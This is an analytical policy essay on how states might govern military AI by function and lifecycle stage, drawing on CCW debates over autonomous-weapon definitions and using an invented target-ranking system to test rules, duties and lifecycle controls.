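# Governing military AI by function and lifecycle stage: the international instruments it would take

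## What it means to govern military AI by function and lifecycle stage

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance footage, predict when engines will need repair, defend computer networks, plan supplies and recommend targets. No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed one part of it, autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. Much of military AI falls outside that definition, and many states and researchers want rules that cover it too.

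Some proposals for governing military AI would base the rules on what a system does and apply them at successive stages of its life, from the decision to build it to its retirement. "Governing by function and lifecycle stage" describes these proposals and is not the name of an established treaty or school of thought. Whether they could form an international regime is an open question. A regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies through which states govern one subject, whether or not the rules are legally binding. An instrument is one tool within a regime, such as a reporting duty, a test standard, an export licence or a right of inspection.

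### How arms control usually works

Arms control is agreement between states to restrain how they develop, produce, field or use weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) sort the main types by the stage of a weapon's life they restrict. Nonproliferation agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, aim to prevent access to the underlying technology. Bans, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, let states have the technology but forbid them to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Limitation treaties allow the weapon but cap the number. Other agreements restrict how militaries may use a weapon in war.

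Most arms control agreements start from an object that an outsider can recognise. Negotiators define a missile or a mine, list it, and then count or ban it. When what worries them is hard to observe, they have sometimes regulated something related that is easier to observe. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because a rule against only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, perhaps because governments could observe each other's warships under construction by their own means, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest.

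The survey of past cases also favours simple rules without conditions, such as "no gas", which everyone understands. Early twentieth-century rules that permitted submarines and bombers but restricted their targets collapsed in wartime. This is a problem for regulating AI by what it does, because rules about uses nearly always come with conditions.

### Why software is a poor fit

The example system is an invented case. A company in state A builds it by adapting a general-purpose model (an AI model trained for many tasks) to flag vehicles in drone video and rank them as targets. The company then sells it to the military of state B. Monthly retraining keeps changing the software. An officer in B still formally decides what to strike, so it is a decision-support system (software that informs or recommends a military decision that a human formally makes) and not an autonomous weapon.

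Counting the software would achieve little, because State B can run it on one workstation or a thousand, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Péczeli (2024) argues more generally, in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, that states cannot count many enabling technologies, that on-site inspections do not apply to them, and that satellites and other national means of monitoring are practically useless against them.

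The software also can't be seen from the outside. A drone that feeds the example system looks like any other drone, just as a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. If B let inspectors read the code, their findings would be out of date within weeks. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could update its software after the inspectors left far more easily than it could build more missiles or enrichment plants. They think continuous monitoring of the software, or functions embedded in hardware, might one day solve this problem. Until then, they consider inspections a weak solution, even for states willing to accept them.

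The last difficulty is that the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A road authority could use the same vehicle-recognition code to count lorries. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) note that arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software, data and technology for use in military systems. Some technologies are more dual-use than others, however. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) borrows a two-part measure from earlier political science: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and wider society. General-purpose AI's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and it is deeply integrated into both spheres. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

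That conclusion is probably right about AI in general but less clearly right about particular tasks. Recognising vehicles has plenty of civilian uses, but ranking them for attack has none, and the case for regulating by function depends largely on that difference.

### Rules tied to functions, rules tied to stages

The functional approach means regulating a technology by the task it performs or the purpose it serves, not by its technical type or the object it sits in. For example, the ban on blinding lasers covers lasers intended to blind people permanently, but not "dazzlers", which blind temporarily. Although Scharre and Lamberth prefer simple bans, they see this as a point in favour of rules about purpose, because when states regulate a weapon before it exists, a rule about its intended purpose is more likely to last than one about technical details that may change.

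The approach has practical appeal in the debate on autonomous weapons because people can move on without agreeing what autonomy is. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, by the campaigning organisation Article 36, proposes a structure that starts from how systems function and what users need to understand and manage to control them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) defines AI weapons by AI's role in targeting. Péczeli extends the idea beyond weapons, arguing that states should let emerging technologies develop and constrain their most destabilising applications. In the example system, a functional rule would apply to the ranking of targets, regardless of the type of model or the machine it runs on.

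The other idea is the lifecycle of a system, from the decision to build it through design, training, testing, deployment, use and updating to retirement. A 2025 United Nations report on AI in the military and other security domains describes a "whole-of-life approach" as one that identifies different points of intervention along the lifecycle. Similarly, a control point is a stage or component of a system at which someone can apply a rule and check that others follow it. The example system has several, including the adaptation in A, the sale, B's acceptance tests and each monthly update. Diplomats had already seen a six-stage division of the lifecycle in 2018.

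Rules for military AI need to specify both the function and the lifecycle stage they cover. If states agreed only that target-ranking software must be reliable, the company in A could say that reliability depends on how B uses the product, B could say that it relied on the company's tests, and neither would have tested the version now running. Assigning duties by stage settles who must do what, and when. If states agreed only on lifecycle duties, requiring design records, tests and notices of updates for all military AI, those duties would fall as heavily on the program that schedules truck maintenance as on the one that picks targets. Armies would then have good reason to refuse the duties or to comply only on paper.

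Rules based on function and rules based on lifecycle stage don't always fit together, though. A general-purpose model has no military function when its original developer trains it, so a rule based on function can't apply at that stage. States can start the rules later, when the company in A adapts the model, and accept that the rules won't cover training, the most expensive step. Or they can regulate civilian development, which many governments would resist.

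### What states asked for in 2025

The best evidence of official support for combining function and lifecycle stage is the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025, A/80/78), the Secretary-General's first report on the subject. The General Assembly had asked António Guterres to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, count 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. They report that many states called for governance that covers the entire lifecycle and focuses on the application and use of AI rather than the technology itself. The stages the states list begin before design and run through development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale and procurement to decommissioning.

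This is fairly thin support for a general direction. Thirty-one states replied, about a sixth of the UN's membership, while 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons the year before. The annex includes replies from China, Russia, India and Israel, but not from the United States. The summary doesn't give the number of states that backed each point, and it also records opposition. Several states rejected the idea of agreeing norms, rules and principles for responsible development and use, some saw no present need for new legal measures, and there were warnings against "arbitrary" oversight mechanisms and discriminatory export controls. Guterres called AI technologies "inherently repurposeable" and urged states to examine how the line between civilian development and military use is blurring.

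The report led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. NDTV reported that India's ambassador also used the language of stages there, saying that states must preserve human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle".

### Three other places to start

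Many campaigners and states would begin with a ban on a category of weapon. In the CCW, support has grown for a two-tier structure that would prohibit autonomous weapons that no one can use in compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and restrict the rest. A ban gives everyone a clear line and helps to stigmatise the weapon, which is how the landmine and cluster munition treaties work. But a ban needs a defined category, and AI as a whole is very broad. Scharre and Lamberth compare a rule of "no AI" to states deciding on "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. The narrower category of autonomous weapons, whose definition states still dispute, would leave out the example system because an officer approves each strike. A weapon ban would not apply even when the officer approves a ranked list in a few seconds and may contribute little more than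 a signature.

Limits on inputs, above all on advanced chips, give governments something physical to control again. Factories for advanced chips are expensive, and the supply chain has bottlenecks. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, consider export controls on algorithms hard to enforce and suggest regulating chips, the machines that make them or cloud computing instead. But more efficient methods reduce the computing power that a given task needs, and a state that loses access has a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. A chip limit also can't separate military from civilian functions, because the same processors can train a medical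 model or a target classifier. It might barely affect the company in A, which adapts a model that someone else has already paid to train. Persi Paoli and colleagues mention controls on specific applications as the alternative, which would be a return to the functional approach.

Other governments hold that existing law is enough. They have a solid starting point, because the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies at all stages of the AI lifecycle, according to a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires each party to review for itself whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. The *AWS Legal Review Series*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, proposes adding to this legal review a "functional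 review" of whether an autonomous weapon's software can perform targeting tasks within the law. This would take no new treaty. But every state would still judge its own systems by its own reading of the rules, and Guterres observed that how those rules apply to AI is partly unresolved. State B might conclude that the example system is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, and never review it. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states close this gap by agreeing to count decision-support systems as means or methods of warfare. That would itself be a new international commitment, though a modest one, so relying on existing law alone seems to leave the gap open.

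### The instruments

A regime built on functions and stages need not be a single treaty. Persi Paoli and colleagues thought one unlikely in the near future and recommended a "web of responses" aimed at different groups. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses the term "regime complex" for such an arrangement: partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Its builders would have to choose which functions to cover and where to divide a system's life, and they could draw on the record of chemical, biological, missile and cyber agreements. The instruments themselves would be these:

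- Testing and legal review before deployment. Engineers use the abbreviation TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) for the technical checks that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. With the example system, the hard part is deciding which monthly updates call for a new round.
- Reporting and transparency between states. This includes confidence-building measures, voluntary or agreed steps, such as exchanging information, that lower suspicion without limiting anyone's forces.
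- Audits and verification. In an audit, someone who did not produce the records, processes or system examines them, inside a state or its suppliers. Verification of a treaty means that other states or an international body check whether a party keeps its commitments, and has nothing to do with the "verification" in TEVV.
- Export and transfer controls, which would apply to the sale from A to B and perhaps to every update that follows it.
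- Limits on use, such as conditions on where B's commanders may rely on the rankings, against what targets and with how much human judgement.
- Enforcement, and the institutions to carry it out. Péczeli sets out the trade-off. Legally binding agreements make it easier to inspect and to settle disputes, but they take long to negotiate and adapt slowly. States can agree informal commitments quickly and adjust them as the technology changes, and can drop them just as easily.

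## Choosing which military functions the rules cover

The drafters of a rule based on function have to describe the systems it covers by naming a task, such as selecting targets, and often an effect, such as killing people. They also have to decide how much a human can do before the task stops counting as the machine's, and whether coverage depends on what a system's designers intended, what its users do with it or what it is able to do. A small change to any of these choices can bring a whole class of software under the rule or exempt it.

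### Ranking functions by risk

Logistics is the obvious candidate for the lightest rules. If software predicts the wrong date for an engine failure, a truck breaks down or a sound part is wasted, and a mechanic will probably notice. Errors in intelligence analysis are harder to spot, because a mistaken summary of satellite images gets repeated as fact in someone else's briefing. An error in decision support for targeting is one step from an attack, but a human can still catch it, whereas a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself removes that check.

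Cyber operations are harder to place. Blocking suspicious traffic on a military network is close to what any bank does, but software that attacks an enemy's network may spread to civilian networks faster than its operators can follow. Nuclear command and control, which includes both warning of an attack and the order to launch, belongs at the top. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* calls it the clearest red line because of the stakes, the speed of events and the unpredictability of AI in real conditions.

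This ranking depends mostly on how much harm an error can do and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Errors can have the same cause in every function. Machine-learning models are often brittle, meaning their performance drops quickly in conditions missing from their training data, even when a person would think the difference irrelevant. A targeting model trained on forest images may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A model that forecasts demand for spare parts could fail for the same reason, with much less at stake. Some functions also carry a risk of escalation. In the paper's example, a system patrolling a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends it.

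Risk varies within a function too. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), separates targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, from those that are military only because of their present use. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back on its ordinary route by the time a weapon strikes it. An autonomous weapon aimed only at tanks is much less likely to hit something that is no longer a military target. In the example system, ranking tanks is therefore less risky than ranking "vehicles".

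A function can also move up the ranking when someone connects its output to something else. Intelligence software that describes videos becomes more dangerous once its descriptions automatically feed a target list. A fixed table of functions and risk levels would not reflect this, so the rules would have to depend on where the output goes as well as what the software does.

### The dispute over "lethal" and "identify"

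States have done most of their detailed drafting on one function, selecting and engaging targets. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the CCW held 30 days of formal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising the "rolling text" it worked from. The states had no agreed definition of LAWS, so they looked for a "working characterisation" and argued at length over two words.

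Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping "lethal", pointing out that the word is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to delete it, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon rather than being a property of the weapon itself, and that the word might open a loophole for systems that injure people or damage objects. Read strictly, it could exclude a laser that shoots down drones or a munition that destroys unattended radars, even if the weapon chose every target itself. Deleting the word would bring all of these systems within scope.

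The ICRC suggested keeping the word "lethal" and explaining that it excludes less than it seems to. In September 2025 the chair's draft tied "lethal" to the capacity to kill a person and added that a system still counted if someone used it without causing death. By the end of that week he had cut this to a single sentence about loss of life, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society record of the talks. Israel and the United States gave the general idea initial support. Clarifying the word this way closes most of the loophole, since nearly any weapon that can destroy a vehicle can kill the people inside. A system that could disable machines but not kill anyone would probably still be excluded.

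States disagreed over whether the characterisation should cover only systems that identify targets as well as select and engage them. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include "identify". They regard identification as a precondition for selection and as essential to distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and they warned that leaving the word out could extend the talks to guided missiles. Most other states, including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that the extra word might narrow the scope too much.

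The two wordings would give different results if, for example, an analyst marked twenty vehicles as hostile and a munition then chose which one to hit. The shorter wording would cover the munition because it selects and engages a target. Under the longer wording, the munition's owner could say that the rules don't apply because the analyst did the identifying. The longer wording also does less to prevent overreach than its supporters hoped. A definition in American submissions to the UN already includes "identify", and critics say it could still cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

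Bruun and colleagues think these technical disagreements come from states' interests in how broad the work should be. That seems right, because a state that already fields a weapon has a reason to prefer wording that excludes it. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition among the main disagreements and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus.

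### What states agreed in September 2026

The group did reach consensus. Early in 2026, In den Bosch had presented a text that restored "identify" and added a subparagraph, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The subparagraph provides that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 18 December 2025). Without it, a state could have argued that an operator who entered "tanks" as the target type had already identified the targets.

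The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". It must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and causing death by doing so, without an operator intervening.

States that wanted the narrower wording therefore kept both of their words. The phrase "capable of", however, broadens the coverage. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record before the adoption that the phrase governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. On this reading, a weapon that can kill without an operator's intervention is covered even if its owner uses it only against empty vehicles. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function.

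He also explained how much a human has to decide for a system to fall outside the characterisation. A system falls within it if personnel specify a class of targets and the system itself identifies and attacks objects in that class. If personnel have picked out a particular formation themselves, the system apparently falls outside it. Two armies could therefore use the same munition and disagree about whether the characterisation applies.

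In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari examines a different phrase, "operating together". Earlier drafts had instead required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would fail that test, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. The chair said the meaning was essentially the same, which Sari doubts. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the part that spots a target and the part that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon system. Software that is not a weapon might count as a component of one simply because it can feed a targeting process that includes an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to give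 it a legal review. Sari is unsure whether states intended this.

Paragraph 25 is not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterisation is only descriptive and the text creates no new obligations. The ICRC had called the draft paragraph workable and urged states not to narrow it. States reacted to the finished report at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's next review conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions on these weapons. The review conference met in November but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty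 mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

States can probably agree on a description more easily when no duties depend on it. If they negotiate duties, those with the most to lose will have strong reason to reopen paragraph 25. Still, the text shows that states as far apart as Austria and Russia can describe a military function in the same words, which looked doubtful a year earlier.

### A definition based on behaviour

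The CCW wording starts from weapons that act without an operator's intervention. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* starts from the ways in which AI fails, and proposes that military systems receive extra oversight when they meet two criteria:

- The system can't do its job without machine learning or similar methods, and these bring risks specific to AI. Examples are misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, getting worse after deployment (drift) and failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
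- At least one capability that depends on AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, or to advice on them. The system must have some degree of autonomy, but it makes no difference whether a human oversees it.

The paper objects to thresholds such as "full autonomy" because they leave out most of the systems that armies use. One influential definition would apply only to systems that expand their capabilities beyond human expectations with no human intervention, which few weapons in service, if any, can do. Other labels fail because a system doesn't stay in one category. A loitering munition, which circles over an area before diving at a target, may need a human's authorisation to attack on one mission and attack on its own on the next. Software that advises commanders may shape a decision to kill without carrying it out.

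The first criterion excludes some weapons that the CCW text might cover. The Israeli Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that seeks out radar signals, has simple tracking functions and behaves predictably. The paper leaves such weapons to existing regulation. The second criterion adds many systems because it covers advisory software. The paper's list of relevant systems includes Project Maven, an American program it classes under command and control, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has deployed.

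The definition's first criterion depends partly on technique, which is a weakness in a rule meant to regulate the task regardless of the method. A program that ranked targets with hand-written rules would not meet the criterion, even if those rules were bad. The paper accepts this because opacity and drift are problems of modern AI and call for different tests. But developers would have an incentive to argue that their machine learning is not "necessary", or that it does not pose the listed risks. Deciding whether a system drifts also takes evidence about its behaviour, and the developer who wants to avoid the rules holds most of that evidence.

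### How the example system fares

State B could set up the example system in several ways. In the original arrangement, an officer approves each strike and a separate unit carries it out. In a second, B links the software to an armed drone and makes the officer's approval an optional setting. B always leaves it on, but if B turned it off, the drone would attack the top-ranked vehicle without approval. In a third, B buys a version that can't recognise vehicles. Analysts mark the hostile ones, and the software chooses among them and launches the attack with no further approval.

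| Definition | Officer approves each strike | Approval is a setting that B could switch off | Analysts mark vehicles, software chooses and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select and engage | Out | In if ability counts, out if only actual use counts | In |
| Identify, select and engage | Out | In if ability counts, out if only actual use counts | Probably out |
| Paragraph 25 (2026) | Probably out | In | Probably out |
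| Behaviour-based definition | In | In | In |

The original arrangement is only "probably" excluded under paragraph 25 because of the problem Sari raises. If B also has autonomous munitions that could receive the ranked list directly, the software might count as one component of a larger system. The company in A would have no way of knowing this when it sold the software.

The second column shows how much coverage depends on the test of ability. B has the same software and the same officer in the first two arrangements, and its daily practice may look identical in both. The third arrangement gives the machine the final decision to attack, yet two of the four definitions would probably leave it out because a human identifies the target. Only the behaviour-based definition covers all three arrangements, and it still leaves out the road authority's lorry counter, because nobody there is deciding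 whether to use force.

### Keeping systems in scope

Critics of the functional approach can object that functions are easy to relabel. The company in A might sell its product as "scene analysis", and B might file the ranked list under intelligence. Relabelling could work if coverage depended on the declared purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention does rely on purpose, backed by a large inspection system. Paragraph 25 and the behaviour-based definition both depend on what a system does or can do, so its label matters less. An examiner could run the software on recorded drone footage and see whether it returns a list of vehicles ranked by priority for attack.

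That reply is partly right, but someone has to give the examiner access, and it is hard to say where a system's abilities end. With enough extra work, the road authority's program could rank targets too. If "capable" includes everything software could do after modification, the rules will cover most civilian image recognition. If it includes only what the software does when delivered, B can keep the attack module in a separate file until a war starts. A sensible middle course would be to count whatever operators can make the system do with the settings, components and instructions they already have. That would include the module in B's file but not the road authority's program.

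General-purpose models raise a different problem because one model can serve several functions. The paper lists command, targeting and report synthesis among the uses of Defense Llama, a system that the American company Scale AI has demonstrated. Such a tool could both summarise fuel reports and suggest targets. Strict rules for the underlying model would burden both tasks, while exempting the model would leave the dangerous one unregulated. Regulators can instead attach the rules to an application, meaning the model together with the data, instructions and connections that suit it to one task. This works for the example system, which has a fixed job, but less well for a chat tool, where the user chooses the function by typing a question. For a chat tool, an army could either block targeting requests in the ordinary version or accept the targeting rules for the whole tool.

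Rules for clusters of similar uses would help with both problems. States could cover every use that finds, scores, ranks or recommends people or objects for attack, instead of listing "target ranking" as a function. A product renamed "threat prioritisation" would still be covered, and a new product that did the same job would be covered without an amendment. Uses should be grouped by the harm an error can do, so software that detects missile launches might belong with nuclear command rather than with other intelligence tools. States would still have to argue about where each cluster ends. For example, a digital map of enemy positions helps with an attack, but armies would certainly argue that it only provides information. There would be fewer boundaries to argue about, though, than in a long list of functions, where every entry has its own.

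The hardest case is a human's formal approval, which keeps the example system outside weapons rules even when the approval provides little real control. According to the 2025 paper, users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene. Under the behaviour-based definition, human oversight does not affect whether a system is in scope, so formal approval would not exclude it.

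This approach has two drawbacks. "Advice" on lethal force is a broad term, and a state could fairly ask whether it includes an intelligence summary or a weather forecast. Also, an officer with enough time and an independent source of information can catch mistakes, and armies would have one less reason to keep that post if the duties were the same without it. It would make more sense to put advisory software and autonomous weapons in the same cluster but grade the duties. Testing and record-keeping could apply to both, and the strictest limits only to systems that can attack without approval.

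The CCW would be an awkward place to negotiate such a cluster. Its expert group's mandate covered only lethal autonomous weapons, and some members thought even guided missiles were outside it. The UN's newer discussions on military AI are broad enough to include decision support, but so far they have been informal exchanges rather than negotiations.

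## Dividing a system's life into stages where rules can apply

Once states agree that a rule covers software for ranking targets, they still have to decide who owes which duty, and when. The example system involves the developer of the general-purpose model, the company in A that adapts it, the ministry in B that buys it and the officer who acts on its rankings. States can divide the system's life into stages to give each duty to someone able to carry it out. Diplomats and engineers have divided the stages differently, which affects what a regime could require and of whom.

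### The sunrise slide

In April 2018 Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who then chaired the CCW's expert group, showed delegates a diagram known as the "sunrise slide". It marked the points in a weapon's life where people can influence what the machine does. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), the first version had four stages, from research and development to use. Some delegations wanted an earlier stage for national weapons policy or the decision to buy, and a later one for assessing how forces had used the weapon. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) includes both. These are its six stages, with some of what delegations wanted at each:

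- Stage 0, political direction before development. Governments set their policy on developing weapons and decide whether to acquire one.
- Stage 1, research and development. Designers build in the means for an operator to intervene.
- Stage 2, testing, evaluation and certification. The state shows that its forces can use the weapon within the law, and certification covers all likely or intended uses.
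- Stage 3, deployment, training, command and control. Humans set and adjust the mission and decide when and where to use force.
- Stage 4, use and abort. The operator understands the weapon, monitors it and can override it if necessary.
- Stage 5, assessment after use. Investigators can establish who was accountable, which may require a record of what the weapon did.

According to the explanation accompanying the slide, national frameworks could cover all of these stages, while international or industry-level regulation might be limited. Fear of interference in a state's national affairs may be one reason for the limit on international rules. Some delegates raised this worry when they considered checking each other's legal reviews of weapons. Industry standards probably fit best in research and testing, where engineers already work to them. They offer little when a government sets its weapons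 policy or a commander decides to attack.

An anti-tank artillery weapon that one delegation presented shows why the early stages need rules. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Humans choose only the target area. Each of the two munitions in the warhead then scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call the munitions back after release. The decision to fire is therefore the only thing to regulate in stage 4, and most of the safeguards have to come from design, testing and training.

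Spreading human control over six stages could let those involved blame one another. Some delegations replied that it would not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every stage. But the group did not settle who would be accountable for what at each stage. Persi Paoli and colleagues later suggested that each state issue a directive giving the various actors clear levels of responsibility throughout the life cycle.

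Naming the stages doesn't settle which one a duty belongs to, either. In April the chair's summary listed reviews alongside testing, but by August the text placed weapons reviews under research and development. A lawyer who reviews only the design will miss faults that appear in tests, but if the lawyer waits for the tests, the ministry may already have spent too much to cancel the project.

The guiding principles that CCW parties endorsed in 2019 kept the idea of stages. One of them, in the text reproduced by SIPRI, provides that human–machine interaction may take place at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) then named eleven stages, from pre-design to decommissioning, including the sale and retirement of a system, which Gill's slide left out. Adding the sale is a clear improvement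 for the example system, because A's government can refuse to let the software go only at that stage. But the resolution only lists the stages. It puts sale after use and doesn't explain how "deployment", "use" and "operation" differ. The process also lacks universal support. The United States and Russia opposed two further resolutions on military AI in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

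### Four components that a rule could control

Lifecycle stages help a regulator decide when to examine a system, but the regulator also needs to know which components to examine. An AI-enabled weapon has at least four that need different controls: the training data, the classifiers, the model and the effector.

Suppose the company in A had built the example system from scratch. The training data would be labelled drone images, and a regulator could require the company to record where they came from and which terrain and vehicles they show. Classifiers sort objects in the footage into categories such as "tank" or "lorry". States could restrict the categories, for instance by excluding any that can't be reliably distinguished from civilian vehicles in drone footage. The model is the trained program, which testers could run on footage it has never processed. The effector is whatever acts on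 the physical world, such as a missile on an armed drone. Inspectors could count missiles or check that a launcher has a lock only a human can release.

The effector is the easiest component to see from outside, but the example system doesn't have one because a separate unit carries out the strikes. Regulators would therefore have to rely on the three software components. Controls on those probably work best for narrow systems trained for one purpose, and less well when the developer starts from a general-purpose model.

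The company may keep complete records of its own drone images and still know little about the much larger body of data the original developer used to train the model. That data is also becoming more varied. At the Geneva exchanges in June 2026, Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) described a shift from traditional military intelligence data to data of all kinds and from all sources. The system may also no longer have a separate classifier. If B's analysts can add a category by typing "fuel lorries", the list of categories that A's government approved at the sale may be out of date the same day.

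If the rules apply to the whole application rather than the underlying model, regulators can add two components to the list: the written instructions that steer the model, and its connections to data sources and weapons. The company in A supplies these parts and B can change them, so regulators can reasonably hold both responsible for them. But a user can change an instruction in minutes without retraining the model, and a regulator watching for new versions of the model would miss the change.

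### Two meanings of "lifecycle"

Engineers have long divided the lives of complicated systems into stages. In *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) adapt a framework from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, reducing its nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. At every stage, people check legal, regulatory and policy requirements, consider the humans involved and their training, and assess the risks. Someone has to take responsibility for each of these activities at each stage, and keep records and logs of key decisions.

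Their worked example is a command-and-control system that connects drones, ground vehicles and crewed platforms:

- In planning, the project team sets out what the system can and can't do and what role the commander will have.
- In design, it works out which laws apply to each platform and whether they conflict.
- In development, it tests each platform alone and then the whole system, because parts that work separately can fail together. The tests include the commander and other operators.
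- In deployment, it assesses the risks of operating in particular environments, and no longer those of the project.

Assaad and Hepworth deliberately leave ethics out of the model, as too broad and subjective to define there.

In June 2026 Zena Assaad, an engineer, and her co-authors, a lawyer and two political scientists, argued in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues) that this picture is incomplete. They accept that the engineering lifecycle helps organisations decide where to put tests and safeguards, but point out that lawyers, ethicists and social scientists often use "lifecycle" differently. On this socio-technical view, a system's life is the continuing interaction of the technology with institutions, laws, professional habits and political incentives, and bias, accountability and human judgement don't belong to any one stage. They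 want planners to ask whether to use a system at all before asking how to use it responsibly. They also want soldiers involved in planning, developers involved after deployment and legal advisers present throughout.

A regulator would check different things under the two approaches. Suppose B's officers approve nearly every vehicle at the top of the list. A regulator following the engineering lifecycle would ask whether the officers had completed their training, whether anyone had assessed the risk of overreliance, and who had signed the assessment. B might pass all of these checks. A regulator following the socio-technical lifecycle would also ask how long officers have for each decision, whether a superior has ever reprimanded one for rejecting a ranking, and whether the unit measures success by its number of strikes. The answers would go back to the people who write the requirements for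 the next version.

The socio-technical inquiry seems more likely to reveal the problem, but rivals would find it much harder to write into an agreement. B might show another government a test report, but it would hardly let foreign officials sit in its targeting cell and watch how officers treat each other. An international regime will therefore probably have to start from engineering stages and leave many of the wider questions to each state's own institutions. Including commanders in the tests, as Assaad and Hepworth propose, would at least provide some evidence about human behaviour.

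States already have many of the institutions they would need. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) describe how armed forces could use existing tools at successive stages. Funding competitions can reward reliable designs, and purchase contracts can require tests. Doctrine and operating procedures can set out how units work with the software, while logbooks and after-action reviews record what happened. They also argue that the military chain of command, in which each level delegates authority to the next, already provides the structure to avoid an accountability gap. This argument is persuasive within an army, but the company in A is not part of B's chain of command. They also acknowledge that these tools vary in strength from state to state, and that states harmonise them only as far as doing so brings military advantage.

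### The example system, stage by stage

Together, these schemes divide the example system's life into ten stages. The sale and the monthly updates have their own rows because responsibility passes from one party to another at those points.

| Stage | Responsible actor | Possible rule | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to acquire | B's defence ministry | Define the purpose, permitted targets and the officer's role before inviting bids | Signed statement of purpose, first risk assessment |
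| Training the general-purpose model | Original developer | None, if the regime covers only military AI | Whatever the developer publishes or agrees to share |
| Adaptation to drone video | Company in A | Record the data used, and let officers reject a ranking easily | Data records, design file |
| Testing and legal review | Company in A and B's ministry | Test the software together with the officers who will use it | Test results, written legal review |
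| Sale | Company and export authority in A | Tell the buyer about known limits | Licence, contract, list of limits |
| Deployment and training | B's armed forces | Train officers and assess risks for each area of operations | Training records, local risk assessments |
| Use | B's commanders and officers | Have an officer confirm each target before an attack | Logs of rankings, approvals and rejections |
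| Monthly update | Company in A and B's armed forces | Identify what changed and who accepted it | Version history, acceptance record |
| Assessment after use | B's armed forces | Compare the rankings with what the strikes hit | After-action reviews, incident reports |
| Retirement or resale | B's defence ministry | Withdraw every copy, or retrain and retest before passing it on | Deletion record or new test results |

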